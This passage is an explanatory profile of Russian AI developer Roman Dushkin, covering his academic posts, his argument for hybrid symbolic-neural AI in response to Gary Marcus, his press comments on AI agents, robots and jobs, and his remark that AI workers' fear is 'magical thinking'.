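# Roman Dushkin's popular writing and media commentary on artificial intelligence

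## Who Roman Dushkin is and where he writes about AI

Roman Viktorovich Dushkin is a Russian developer of artificial intelligence (AI) systems who runs a company and teaches at a Moscow university. He explains AI to the general public in journal articles, on the radio and in short comments to Russian news sites. He argues that the future of AI lies in systems that combine machine learning with explicit reasoning, and that robots will not replace people. He calls the dread some AI workers feel about their own product a kind of "magical thinking".

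### Posts and titles

The National Research Nuclear University MEPhI in Moscow lists Dushkin as a senior lecturer in its Department of Cybernetics, where he has worked since 2023. He teaches functional programming (building software out of mathematical functions), game theory and numerical methods, and runs two project courses. None of these five courses has AI in its title, but he also belongs to the university's centre for advanced AI programmes. In July 2025 he took a 92-hour course at ITMO University on leading such a programme.

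*ИИ-бот как Другой* ("The AI Bot as the Other"; Tikhomirova and Dushkin, 2025), a journal article Dushkin wrote with a philosopher at MEPhI, lists him as a senior lecturer and general director of his company, "A-Ya Expert". The company is named after the first and last letters of the Russian alphabet.

Journalists give Dushkin a higher rank, that of professor. RT's *Профессор Душкин* (2026), a news item from the Russian state-funded broadcaster, has "Professor Dushkin" in its headline and gives his affiliation as the International Research Institute for Control Problems. Petrov (2026) also calls him a professor in *Разработчик ИИ-систем* ("Developer of AI Systems"), a piece for the state news service Vesti. *Эксперт связал страх перед ИИ с «магическим мышлением»* (2026) ("Expert Links Fear of AI to 'Magical Thinking'"), from the Moscow talk station Govorit Moskva, uses the same title and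 adds that he heads A-Ya Expert.

The two ranks could both be correct, since a person can lecture at one institution and be a professor at another, but the lectureship is better supported because it comes from his employer. Only news outlets report the professorship, and neither MEPhI's staff page nor the byline of the 2025 article mentions the institute. The byline is a year older than the news reports, so the appointment may be recent.

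### His technical work, and the ideas it rests on

MEPhI credits Dushkin with ten years of work experience, which must cover only part of his career, because he was publishing in the 1990s. *Why the Future is with Hybrid AI Systems*, his article on combining the two main kinds of AI, cites a 1999 paper that he wrote with G. V. Rybina for a journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The paper covers how a computer can extract and process knowledge with "NE-factors". *Ne* is Russian for "not", and the term refers to knowledge being incomplete, imprecise or uncertain. He returned to the subject in a 115-page work in 2011.

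Research of this sort developed around symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts that people can read. A symbolic program for a road authority might contain a rule that lorries above a certain weight may not cross a certain bridge. An engineer can check and correct that rule. But somebody has to supply every rule, and experts' knowledge is often too vague or patchy to write down as one, a problem the work on NE-factors tries to solve.

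Neural networks take the opposite approach. Tikhomirova and Dushkin define them as mathematical models that simulate particular functions of biological neural networks. In practice, a neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Given enough labelled photographs of lorries and buses, it will learn to tell them apart without anyone writing down the difference, but nobody can easily work out the difference from the weights. Deep learning means training networks with many layers, and most current AI depends on it.

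A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue and respond to text. Tikhomirova and Dushkin give a similar definition, adding that the training data may include more than text. They also claim that these models have absorbed practically the whole of human knowledge and experience. This is a popularizer's exaggeration, since a model learns only from what its developers could collect. In the same article, they warn that earlier models often presented invented data as real.

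The two traditions can also work together. In *Beyond Large Language Models*, Vaishak Belle of the University of Edinburgh describes one simple form of this, which pairs a language model with tools that let it run program code or do symbolic mathematics. This is hybrid AI, the design Dushkin favours.

A more distant goal in Dushkin's work is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can. In 2023 he published a paper on the "symbol grounding problem" in general artificial agents, which is the problem of how a symbol inside a program comes to mean anything. A program can store the word "bridge" and many correct rules for using it without having any connection to an actual bridge. Dushkin's interest in the problem fits his background in symbolic AI, where it is hardest to avoid.

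Much of his applied work has been in transport and smart cities, which use sensors and software to run services such as traffic control. In April 2017 he and two colleagues gave a talk at an IT forum in Nizhny Novgorod on moving from the "safe city" to the "smart city". A 2024 paper covers V2X, the exchange of data between a vehicle and its surroundings, including other vehicles and road equipment. His newest listed paper, from 2026, compares the cost of using several lightweight language-model agents for academic work with the cost of using GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model. He had presented it in September 2025 at a conference on biologically inspired AI. MEPhI also describes him as an expert on federal projects that build technology for government agencies, but doesn't name the projects.

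This record gives weight to what he tells the public about how AI systems are built. It gives him less authority on the labour market or the psychology of AI workers, which journalists also ask him about. When he argues for hybrid AI, he also has a long-standing professional stake in one of the two approaches it combines.

### Writing for journals outside computer science

Some of his writing appears in journals for non-engineers. His article on hybrid AI, a response to the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, is on the website of the Institute for Economic Strategies. His article with Tikhomirova appeared in the philosophical anthropology section of the bulletin of the Moscow State University of Culture and Arts, and it is the fullest example of how he explains a machine to non-engineers.

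It is about why people confide in chatbots, flirt with them or imitate a love affair with them. The two authors discuss this using the philosophical term "the Other", meaning another person through whom one comes to know oneself. They built bots with a male and a female persona and talked to them about care, loneliness, trust and sensuality. The male bot, a youth named Porfiry, ran on Google's Gemini model. They conclude that people turn to such bots out of loneliness, fear of rejection and a need for trust and unconditional acceptance.

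The experiment supports only part of that. Conversations between two researchers and bots they made themselves can show how a bot responds to a lonely message, but not why strangers send such messages. To explain that, the article relies on a general picture of modern life, in which pandemics, political conflict and the merging of online and offline worlds have made closeness harder to find. Tikhomirova and Dushkin cite a Singapore study that offers better evidence on users, drawn from about thirty thousand screenshots of conversations with the companion app Replika. It found that people valued opening up to the bot, but were frightened when it seemed to have a mind and bitter when they realized that the relationship could not become real. Tikhomirova and Dushkin object that studies like this leave the "why" unanswered. The objection is fair, but their own dialogues do not answer that question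 either.

The engineering half of the article is on firmer ground. It takes the reader through a bot part by part:

- A message arrives through an ordinary messaging app, and a connecting layer passes it to the bot. The choice of app makes no difference to the rest.
- A written "persona" sets the bot's character, appearance, purpose and limits. One sample instruction forbids links to Wikipedia.
- A large language model at the centre interprets the request and composes the reply.
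- A separate memory keeps what the model would otherwise lose once a conversation outgrows the amount of text it can take in at one time. If a user mentions a childhood cat, Murzik, the bot can bring Murzik up again much later.
- Triggers start an action when a condition is met, such as a greeting every Monday.
- External modules add web browsing, searches of structured data, image generation and formal logic.

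The logic module is meant to exclude hallucinations, the false statements that a language model generates as fact. But while a module that reasons by rules can catch a contradiction or a faulty inference, it will miss a false statement that doesn't conflict with anything in the bot's knowledge base. The design is still a small working example of the hybrid approach, in which a neural network generates the replies and other components check them and handle memory.

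### Telegram, Habr and books

Telegram and Habr are the two obvious places for a Russian specialist to reach the public directly. Telegram is a messaging app, but in Russia it is also a news medium. Anyone can open a channel, a one-way feed from the owner to subscribers that shows a view count under each post. RT, Vesti and Govorit Moskva all run channels. *Социальное конструирование медиаобраза феномена «искусственного интеллекта» в российских новостных Telegram-каналах* (Goncharova, Lipatova and Napreenko, 2026) examines the image of AI in Russian news channels on Telegram.

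Habr is a website where programmers and engineers publish articles, vote on them and argue in the comments. Its readers know the subject and tend to correct mistakes in public, which makes it a harder test for a popularizer than a news interview. Readers can filter articles in its *Artificial Intelligence* section by rating and difficulty. The site also shows reading time and readership. For example, a guide to using Anthropic's Claude from Russia is labelled "easy" and has a reading time of nine minutes and 6,600 readers.

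Neither Dushkin's staff page nor the press items that quote him mention a Telegram channel, Habr page or video channel of his, so his following can't be judged from subscriber figures, votes or comments. MEPhI calls him the author of popular-science and educational publications on AI and digital technology but lists no titles, so reviews of his books can't be counted either.

### Comments to radio and news sites

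Dushkin probably reaches his largest audience through the press, where he also has the least space. Usually a journalist needs an expert on a topic of the day, Dushkin supplies a few sentences, and the site prints them under its own headline, with some loosely related news at the end. On 23 September 2026, Govorit Moskva turned his on-air remarks about fear among AI workers into a short text with one long quotation, prompted by a *Financial Times* report on psychological strain in the industry. On 27 August, Petrov had done much the same at Vesti with Dushkin's remarks on robots.

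Dushkin's name appears in neither headline. He is an "expert" in one and a "developer of AI systems" in the other, so a reader who skims the news sees only a claim and a credential. The quotations have also been edited. The one at Vesti has two ellipses and a bracketed insertion within a few lines, so some of what he said is missing.

On 9 June 2026, the news site Gazeta.Ru ran an interview with Dushkin. RT published its own version the following evening, with a link to the original. RT quoted one sentence from Dushkin, on how an AI agent works, and paraphrased the rest, including a statistic that 55% of requests to such systems in 2025 concerned personal matters and 30% concerned work.

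RT does not say who counted the requests, in which country or on which service. Dushkin is therefore the only source given for a figure that he is unlikely to have measured himself. According to the headline, users turn to AI "more often" with personal questions, but a split for a single year cannot show an increase without the 2024 split for comparison. Dushkin may well have given Gazeta.Ru the earlier number or named the study, but RT's report includes neither.

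This is not peculiar to Dushkin. On 2 October 2026 Vesti published a survey by the online retailer Ozon, which it had taken from RT. *Аналитики раскрыли, сколько россиян ежедневно используют ИИ* (Shafirko, 2026) reports under its headline that 32% of surveyed Russians use AI every day, but its first sentence drops "surveyed" and reports that every third Russian does.

This kind of retelling also makes the number of search results for his name an unreliable measure of his reach. A search will return the Gazeta.Ru interview and the RT item as two results, though both come from the same interview, and any site that copied RT would add a third.

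## The argument that the future belongs to hybrid AI

Dushkin argued for hybrid AI in *Why the Future is with Hybrid AI Systems*, published in Economic Strategies' *#6. For the High Norm* (2018). He was responding to *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), a January paper that listed ten weaknesses of the technique and concluded that researchers would have to supplement it with other methods to reach AGI. By 6 January, Marcus's paper had set off the year's first Twitter debate about AI, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018).

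In his abstract, Dushkin calls Marcus's tone pessimistic and says Marcus tends to rethink results that are still intermediate, but both men favor hybrid models. Marcus says he does not want to abandon deep learning, and he recommends hybrid models as one of four directions, alongside learning without labels, borrowing from psychology and setting harder tests. Dushkin presents hybrid models as the future of the field. The idea was not new in 2018, as his own references include a 1995 book called *Hybrid Intelligent Systems*.

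### What Marcus found wrong with deep learning

Marcus describes deep learning as a statistical technique for classifying patterns. A trained network works well on new inputs that resemble its training examples, but it often fails on unfamiliar kinds of input.

He had found this on a very small scale in 1997, when he trained networks to output the same number they were given. The numbers were in binary, with one input unit and one output unit per digit, and all the training examples were even. The networks correctly copied some even numbers missing from the training set, but they failed on every odd number, giving 14 for 15, for example.

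In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110. Every even number ends in 0, so the training never required the last output unit to switch on. Adding units and layers made no difference. An ordinary line of code that returns its input would have passed at once, because it contains a variable, a placeholder that can stand for any number.

Marcus argues that the much larger networks of 2017 had the same weakness. A system trained on the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers at the company Vicarious changed the game slightly, by moving the paddle up the screen or putting a wall in the middle. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added irrelevant sentences to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

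He also complains about the amount of data deep learning needs. It worked best with thousands or millions of examples, while a person may need only a definition. Anyone told that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 but under 21 can say whether a friend has one. Networks also learned correlations without any representation of cause. Their decisions depended on millions of weights that no engineer could interpret, which is a liability in medical diagnosis or financial trading, where people may want to know the reason for a decision.

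Dushkin's references suggest that the complaints that interested him were poor transfer and unexplained decisions, the faults that a layer of explicit rules seems best able to fix. He cites the Vicarious experiment and another study from Marcus's paper, in which researchers at Berkeley and OpenAI found game-playing networks easy to fool. He also cites a report on projects that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding to open up the "black boxes" of AI, and a paper on how expert systems, the classic symbolic programs, can explain their conclusions.

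### Hype and the winter that did not come

Marcus also worried about the field's reputation. In the 1970s, a critical report by the British mathematician James Lighthill helped bring on an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, and Marcus thought inflated promises could cause another. One of his examples is a claim by Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Another is M, a general-purpose assistant that Facebook launched in 2015 and later cut back to chores such as calendar entries.

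Dushkin's abstract attributes the warning about hype to Marcus. Alongside the warning, he cites a Russian news item from July 2017 whose headline gives the research firm Gartner's view that hype was harming both the technology and consumers. The worry has a long history. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) compares Marcus's list with a survey that Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, made in the first round of the same debate, but it also finds something new in Marcus's list.

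No AI winter followed. In 2012 and again in 2018, Marcus warned that deep learning would hit a wall. He repeated the warning in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). Hoffmann later interviewed him for *‘Not on the Best Path’* about why large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". Capabilities kept rising after each warning, so the warnings deserve little weight as forecasts.

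Some enthusiasts' predictions were no more accurate. Hospitals still train radiologists, although Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in 2016 that people should stop training them because neural networks would obviously do better within five years. The Nautilus essay opens with his prediction.

### From camera to decision

Dushkin explains his design most fully in *Semantic Supervised Training for General Artificial Cognitive Agents* (2021), a theoretical paper he wrote with Vladimir Stepankov of MEPhI. Dushkin and Stepankov start from the familiar trade-off between rules that people can read and networks that learn from examples. They also deny that recognition amounts to understanding. They write that a bee can recognize a flower with nectar in it without understanding what it is doing or why.

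Their proposed machine would work in four steps:

1. Neural networks take signals from sensors, such as a camera and a microphone, and merge them into one description of the scene.
2. The description goes to a memory made of linked concepts. Concepts that fit the scene become active, along with others linked to them. The memory draws on a store of general knowledge and a store of the machine's own experience, and updates both.
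3. A symbolic program takes the active concepts, lists the possible responses and picks the best one by explicit inference.
4. Another neural network puts the decision into a form that people or other machines can use, and sends it to whatever device will carry it out.

The neural side passes concepts to the symbolic side, so the symbolic program handles only statements such as "there is an ambulance on the east road", never pixels or sounds. Dushkin and Stepankov did not build the machine, and they leave open whether it should decide by inference alone or also use some simulation of emotion.

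Suppose a system of this kind runs the signals at a crossroads. The camera network reports seven vehicles waiting on the north road and two on the east road, and it labels one of those two an ambulance, with 92% confidence. The symbolic program has these rules, in order of priority:

- Never show green to two roads that cross.
- If there is an emergency vehicle on a road, with confidence above 90%, that road goes next.
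- Otherwise, the road with the longest queue goes next.

Based on queue length alone, the north road would have priority, seven to two. But the ambulance rule ranks higher, and it applies because 92% exceeds the 90% threshold. The top rule then keeps the east road at red until the north road has stopped. The program can print the steps it followed: the east road goes next because of an emergency vehicle at 92%, and the north road turns red first because the roads cross. An engineer who dislikes the result can raise the threshold or reorder the rules. If a single network set the signal directly from the camera picture, the engineer would have no rule to edit and would have to retrain and retest the network.

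But the explanation starts from "ambulance, 92%" and doesn't show why the network gave that label to what may have been a white van. The rules will act on the label even if it is wrong. Marcus's paper gives many examples of such mistakes, including a lightly defaced stop sign that a network classified as a speed limit sign.

Dushkin's references include methods for such cases, such as the Dempster–Shafer theory for combining uncertain evidence and Lotfi Zadeh's work on vague terms like a "long" queue. These methods let a program treat a doubtful fact with more care, but they need a sound estimate of how doubtful it is. If that estimate comes from the network, the program will still accept mistakes that the network is confident about. The hybrid system can explain its choice of signal, but not how the network arrived at the facts behind that choice.

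### How a symbol gets its meaning

The word "ambulance" in those rules raises the symbol grounding problem, since the program would run exactly as before with "X17" in its place.

In *Principles of Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, a paper for a conference in Amsterdam that came out in print in 2023, Dushkin and Stepankov (2022) propose combining several kinds of sensory information to build a network of associated concepts, which then becomes part of the hybrid machine. "Ambulance", for example, would be linked to a shape, the sound of a siren, and other concepts such as "hospital".

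Their 2021 paper illustrates the learning process with a small boy in his grandmother's garden. He finds a slimy brown lump on a sorrel stem, and she tells him it is a slug. He finds a few more and checks with her that they are slugs too. Later he asks whether slugs bite, learns that they are a kind of snail, and so fits the new word into what he already knows about animals. The machine would similarly detect a gap in its network of concepts and put a question to a human teacher. It could also take general knowledge ready-made from a source such as CYC, a large database of common-sense facts.

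The philosophers Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight earlier strategies for grounding symbols and rejected all of them because each relied on meanings it was supposed to produce. Their test, the "zero semantical commitment condition", rules out any meaning supplied in advance or from outside. The machine of 2021 would fail it, since the grandmother already knows what a slug is and people wrote the facts in CYC. A defender could reply that children also learn words from adults who already know them. That seems fair if the goal is a useful machine, but it leaves unexplained where meaning comes from.

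Dushkin had already argued in *On J. Searle's “Chinese Room” from the Hybrid Model* (2020) that a machine could understand. The paper responds to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle argues that following rules, however well, is not understanding. Dushkin defines understanding by drawing on neurophysiology, information theory and cybernetics, and concludes that a machine with his architecture can understand in that sense. Anyone who sides with Searle will dispute this definition, so the argument mostly shifts the disagreement to what understanding means.

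### The thesis after eight years of progress

In 2021 Dushkin and Stepankov wrote that the successes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, "amaze the imagination", though they thought machines' understanding of meaning still needed much improvement.

Later models have dealt with many of the difficulties Marcus listed. They can use "schmister" correctly after one definition and answer whether a polyester shirt would make a salad. As far as Marcus knew in 2018, nobody had tried to tackle that kind of question with deep learning. By 2026 AI had produced computer-checked proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, which require long chains of abstract inference.

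Marcus put "thus far" in the heading of nearly every item, so he can fairly say he was describing the systems of his day, but his paper is out of date as a description of AI in 2026. His prescription has also fared badly. He thought that generalizing beyond the training examples called for "different kinds of solutions", yet the language models that now answer his questions are still deep networks, trained on far more data and with no hand-written grammar or physics.

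Some of his complaints still apply. A language model can learn a word from a single definition, but only because it has already trained on an enormous amount of text. Its weights are hard to interpret, and it sometimes states falsehoods as fact.

The proofs give defenders of hybrid AI their best reply. A proof checker is a purely symbolic program that accepts a proof only if every line follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier lines. A language model can propose a step, get an error message from the checker and try again. Many systems also write and run code, or search through alternatives with an explicit procedure. By Belle's description, a language model with such tools is a simple hybrid. On that reading, Dushkin was right, because some of the most impressive AI of 2026 is hybrid.

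But if a network with a calculator counts as hybrid, then almost any useful system does, and the thesis could hardly have turned out false. A more informative question is which part makes the decisions. In Dushkin and Stepankov's design, networks handle perception and language, and a symbolic program decides what to do. Marcus suggested much the same division, with deep learning for perception and symbols for inference. When a language model works with a proof checker, the network chooses what to try and produces the argument, and the symbolic program checks it. This is nearly the reverse of Dushkin and Stepankov's design. If the checker only certifies a finished proof, mathematicians would still have the discovery without it, but they would lose their certainty that the proof is correct.

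Only the modest version of the thesis therefore holds, that a neural network is more reliable when exact programs check its work. Dushkin's own practice has moved toward this version. The chatbot he and Tikhomirova described in 2025 is built around a language model, with formal logic as an add-on module.

Even the modest version of the argument works only if someone can write down what counts as correct. This is possible in mathematics, where anyone can also check a proof without knowing how its human or machine author came up with it. It is harder in traffic control. A program can guarantee that two crossing roads never have a green light at the same time, but no one can write a rule for recognizing whether a white van is an ambulance.

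## What he says agents and robots will change

In two press comments on how AI will affect ordinary life, Dushkin told Gazeta.Ru on 9 June 2026 what people ask AI agents to do, and told Vesti on 27 August that robots would not replace people. The agents are already much more widespread than the robots.

### Where the 55% comes from

The figures RT took from Dushkin's interview, 55% of requests personal and 30% about work, almost certainly come from *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Harvard and the AI search company Perplexity. In the study, 55% of requests were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. RT left out the educational share.

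The figures cover only AI agents, the term used in RT's first sentence, and not chatbots, although RT's headline refers more broadly to "AI". Yang and colleagues counted requests to Comet Assistant, an agent built into Perplexity's web browser. They included a request only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another program, such as an email client or a calendar. They did not count web searches.

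They also come from an unusual group. The split is based on a random sample of 100,000 people who used the agent on desktop computers between 9 July and 22 October 2025. At first Perplexity offered the browser only to people on its $200-a-month plan and some from a waiting list, before opening it to everyone on 2 October. That first group made up 4.3% of users but sent 18.9% of the agent requests. Yang and colleagues also excluded corporate accounts, which probably lowered the share of work-related use.

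In the Perplexity data, requests to agents shifted over time from travel and media toward productivity, learning and careers, which hardly supports the rise in personal questions that RT's headline reports. The headline is right about chatbots, though. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Work messages also grew, but more slowly.

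Russian chatbot users seem to ask about work even less. In January–April 2026, work, science and careers accounted for 23.4% of queries to Yandex's Alisa AI from computers but only 4.4% from mobile devices, according to www1.ru's *AI instead of endless searching* (2026). Dushkin's 30% therefore probably doesn't describe Russians who mostly use chatbots on their phones.

The split for agents also depends heavily on the product. Codex, OpenAI's agent, began as a tool for programmers, and *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that software is still its main use. Another study, cited in *How are AI agents used?* (2026), found that programming took up 58% of the tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) used by developers who reach models through the marketplace OpenRouter.

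Few private users had an agent of this kind when Dushkin gave his interview. In June 2026, fewer than 1% of active users on OpenAI's personal plans had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% on its business plans. Weekly use had grown more than fivefold since January.

### Planning a trip with a chatbot and with an agent

Dushkin told Gazeta.Ru that an agent works out its own sequence of actions, carries them out, analyses the feedback and corrects its plan. Yang and colleagues describe the same cycle as thinking, acting and observing.

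Suppose someone in Moscow wants a weekend in Kazan for under 30,000 roubles. A chatbot can suggest a night train on Friday, a hotel and a list of sights. The traveller then goes to the railway's website, finds that the train is full, and has to come back and ask for another suggestion. An agent would do more of this itself:

1. **Plan.** It decides to find a train for Friday night, find a hotel for two nights, check the total and book.
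2. **Act.** It opens the railway's website and searches for Friday's trains.
3. **Read the result.** There are no seats left on Friday, but there are some on Saturday morning.
4. **Correct the plan.** It moves the departure to Saturday, cuts the hotel stay to one night and goes on to search for a room.

The agent repeats the cycle for the hotel and the booking. A careful designer would make it ask the traveller before paying.

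The distinction between agents and chatbots is useful, but less sharp than it sounds. RT paraphrases Dushkin as citing the search for information as one sign of an agent's independence, but many chatbots can also search the web. ChatGPT and Codex both do some of each kind of work. Johnston and colleagues report that in one week of June 2026, ChatGPT used at least one outside tool in 21.9% of its turns, and Codex did so in 60.3%.

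Reading the result matters because small errors add up. If each step has a 95% chance of success, the chance that ten steps in a row all succeed is only about 60% (0.95 to the power of 10). An agent can retry a failed step only if it notices the failure. It can notice a message that a train is full, but it may miss a ticket booked for the wrong weekend because the confirmation looks normal.

Sergei Zhitinsky, the founder of Git in Sky, gave a similar warning in *Назван главный риск при поручении длинных задач ИИ-агентам* ("The Main Risk in Giving AI Agents Long Tasks"; Shafirko, 2026). He thinks the main danger in long tasks is that nobody checks the key actions along the way. The same article cites figures from METR, an American research organization, for the length of task that the best agents complete in about half of their attempts. That length rose from about an hour in February 2025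 to more than six hours a year later, and in March 2026 METR put an experimental Anthropic model at 16 hours or more. A traveller would want an agent to succeed far more than half the time before trusting it with a bank card.

Early users mostly gave agents simpler tasks than arranging a weekend away. The most common task in the Perplexity study was help with course exercises, at 9% of requests, followed by summarizing research and editing documents, at 7% each. Dushkin's account of how an agent works is accurate. How much agents change daily life depends on how often the cycle succeeds, which RT's short version of the interview doesn't cover.

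### Several small models or one large one

An agent usually calls its language model at every turn of the cycle, so a long task can become expensive. Dushkin's 2026 paper on lightweight agents, which MEPhI's *Dushkin Roman V* lists as "Cost-Efficient Distributed AI Architectures", addresses this problem by comparing a group of agents running on small models with GPT-4o as a "monolith", a single large model that does everything.

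The title suggests that the small agents save money, but MEPhI's entry gives no tasks, prices or results. Any saving would depend partly on how often the small agents fail. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a job takes ten steps, and each costs 10 roubles on the large model and 1 rouble on a small one, the large model costs 100 roubles per job and the small agents cost 10. If the small agents fail at a share *p* of the jobs, and the large model must redo those from the start, the average cost is 10 + 100*p* roubles. The small agents are cheaper as long as they fail at fewer than 90% of the jobs.

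This calculation makes small models look almost unbeatable only because it leaves out the cost of having people check the results. Somebody has to notice when a job has failed, and half an hour of a lecturer's time can easily cost more than either system.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues more broadly for Dushkin's position. It argues that developers send even fairly simple subtasks to one large general-purpose model, partly because companies have already committed to that approach, and it outlines a way to move existing agents to smaller models.

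OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models since Dushkin presented the paper in September 2025, and small models have also improved. In the article that includes Dushkin's comment on robots, Petrov cites the platform Nodul as reporting that Russian developers cut the cost of AI generation several times over within a year. Any exact saving from 2025 is therefore out of date, but the choice between one model and several remains. Dushkin's interest in dividing work between models fits his preference for hybrid AI, which also gives different jobs to different components.

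### Robots where people cannot go

Dushkin told Vesti that "a robot will not replace a human". He said robots, especially humanoid ones, will work primarily in places where people cannot be because of their biology, or find it very hard to be. He also mentioned a view that robots will fly to Mars and perhaps Venus.

The first statement does not follow from the second. "Primarily" indicates where robots will be most useful or where they will be used first, and a machine proven in a damaged reactor could later work in a warehouse. Petrov adds, in his own paraphrase, that people should not assume robotic systems will do human work. But the same article opens with a prediction that the nearest changes will involve automating complex processes, partly through robotics. It is hard to see how that could happen without robots taking over some tasks from people. Car factories have used robots for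 welding and painting for decades, in buildings where people can work.

The emphasis on humanoid robots is also odd. A human shape is most useful around stairs, door handles and hand tools, which people designed for their own bodies. Mars has none of these, and the rovers there use wheels. Dushkin's strongest example would be a place that people built but can no longer safely enter, such as a nuclear plant after an accident.

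Almost 70% of Russians surveyed in February 2026 said they would accept a humanoid robot at home for cooking and cleaning, according to www1.ru's *A Quarter of Russians Fear Losing Their Jobs Due to AI* (2026). The survey covered 1,500 adults in places with more than 100,000 people. People who accept the idea may not be willing to pay for a robot, so this is weak evidence about future sales, but it does show where the demand might be.

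Dushkin also told Vesti that societies that master these "means of production" will surge ahead in science, and that innovation will follow, then everything else. The first step is plausible, since AI contributed to science through the computer-checked proofs of 2026, though these required only software, not robots.

International figures cannot resolve the remaining questions. Yang and colleagues found that richer countries had many more agent users per million people, with a correlation of 0.85 between wealth and usage on a logarithmic scale. Wealth alone could explain this, since people in rich countries can more easily pay for new software.

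If Dushkin is right that societies pull ahead by mastering AI, buying the tools will not be enough. In *Корпоративный ИИ в России* ("Corporate AI in Russia", 2026), the consultancy Strategy Partners reports that 97% of Russian companies are introducing AI but fewer than 15% have brought it into full operation.

### Programmers, designers and copywriters

On 4 November 2026 the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty published a forecast by another expert, Ivan Volkov, in *Эксперты рассказали, каких специалистов заменят нейросети в России* ("Experts Say Which Specialists Neural Networks Will Replace in Russia"). Volkov thinks AI may replace programmers, designers, illustrators and copywriters, which is less definite than the "will" in the headline.

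All four occupations produce files on a computer, so Volkov's forecast is about software and does not contradict what Dushkin said about robots. Dushkin's comment is therefore no reason for office workers to feel reassured. The description of agents he gave in June is closer to Volkov's view, because a program that plans, acts and corrects itself can do some of the work now done at a desk. Ekaterina Nabatnikova, a director at the AIR corporation, goes further in *ИИ-агенты вместо сотрудников* ("AI Agents Instead of Employees", 2026), describing agents that can already handle paperwork, clients and government procurement.

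Research on jobs gives some support to both optimists and pessimists. According to Johnston and colleagues, a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues of job advertisements found that employers wanted fewer people, with lower skills, in the jobs most open to automation. In jobs where people work with AI, employers wanted more people and more complex skills. This is evidence against a blanket promise that AI will not replace anyone, but it doesn't show whole occupations disappearing.

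Other studies help explain why the effects have been uneven. In a field experiment by Dillon and colleagues (2025), workers with an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved time, particularly on email, but there was little sign of change in the number or mix of their tasks. Demirer and colleagues (2026) found that AI raises productivity most when it can carry out several consecutive steps. Agents do this, so experiments with chat-style assistants may understate the effect of agents on jobs.

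Programmers are the best test case because they adopted agents early. Sarkar (2026) found that agents shift programmers' work from typing code to delegating it, and Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that users often correct coding agents. Programmers in these studies still have work to do, but it is a different kind of work. Whether employers will need as many programmers depends on how much more software people want once it becomes cheaper to make, which usage data cannot measure.

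The largest increases were inside OpenAI. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median legal employee's monthly output from Codex and ChatGPT grew 13-fold, and the median researcher's grew more than 50-fold. But Johnston and colleagues measured output in tokens, and a lawyer who generates far more text may not finish more contracts. OpenAI also sells Codex and employs or pays the researchers who did the study. Few other offices resemble OpenAI, because its staff can use the tools without limits.

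Evidence for Russia is thinner. In a working paper for the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, Kapelyushnikov (2026) uses a system of risk scores to produce what he describes as the first estimate in Russian research of AI's potential effect on the country's labour market. These scores measure how exposed a job is, but an employer may take years to act on that exposure, or never do so. Few Russian companies have AI in full operation, so many staff jobs will probably change slowly. Freelance illustrators and copywriters have less protection, because a client can try a chatbot without waiting for a company to adopt it.

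## His claim that fear of AI is "magical thinking"

On 22 September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that people who build and test advanced AI were under growing psychological strain because they thought the technology might seriously endanger society. Dushkin responded the next day on Govorit Moskva, saying that a worker whose head is full of "horror and nightmare" is engaging in a kind of magical thinking, and that even an engineering education does not protect people from it.

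The phrase "fear of AI" in Govorit Moskva's headline is broader than Dushkin's remark, which was about workers in the industry. The station printed two paragraphs from a live broadcast, so he may have given reasons on air that it left out. In the printed text, he also comments on data labelling, the media and national security.

### Who is under strain

Lee Won-ji (2026) summarized the *Financial Times* report for a Korean newspaper in *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”* ("Are We Making a Monster?"). Its main example is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models independently of the companies that make them. Several of its staff had taken leave or seen a counsellor because of mental health difficulties. Four people with knowledge of the matter mentioned intense rounds of testing before each new release and the speed at which the technology was spreading and improving.

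The first of those causes, long hours and fixed deadlines, has nothing to do with beliefs about AI and wears people down in many jobs where nobody fears the product. The second could involve fear of what the models might do. An account of "several" people, with no total and no comparison group, cannot show how much each cause contributes or whether AI testers suffer more than other researchers.

Dushkin started with a different group, the people who label data. They mark what texts or images contain so that a model can learn from them. He said that some of the images are illegal and that looking at them affects the labeller's mind.

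He is right about that. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported on workers in Kenya who had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI through a contractor. All four of those interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes related work inside OpenAI, where a tiny group searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Interviews like these leave little doubt that the harm happens, though they don't show how common it is.

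Dushkin's point about labelling is true, but it does not explain the strain at the institute. A labeller suffers from what is on the screen, while a safety tester may be worried about what a model will do in two years.

### The media's "lens"

Dushkin also said that it now looks as if someone were making a special lens to focus such things on the public, and that the media can whip up fear.

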